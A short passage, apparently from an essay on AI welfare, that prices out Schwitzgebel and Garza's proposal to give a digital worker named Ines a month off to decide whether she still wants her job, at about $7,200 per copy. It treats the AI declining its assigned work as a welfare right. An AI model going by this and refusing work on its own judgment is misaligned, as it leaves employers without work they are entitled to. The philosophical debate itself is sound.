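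An employer could cheaply provide the freedom to reconsider that Schwitzgebel and Garza describe. If Ines costs as much to run as the bookkeeper, giving one tweaked copy a month off to decide whether she still wanted the work would cost about $7,200. That is less than a cent for each of a million planned copies, so the employer's main risk would be that she decided against the work.
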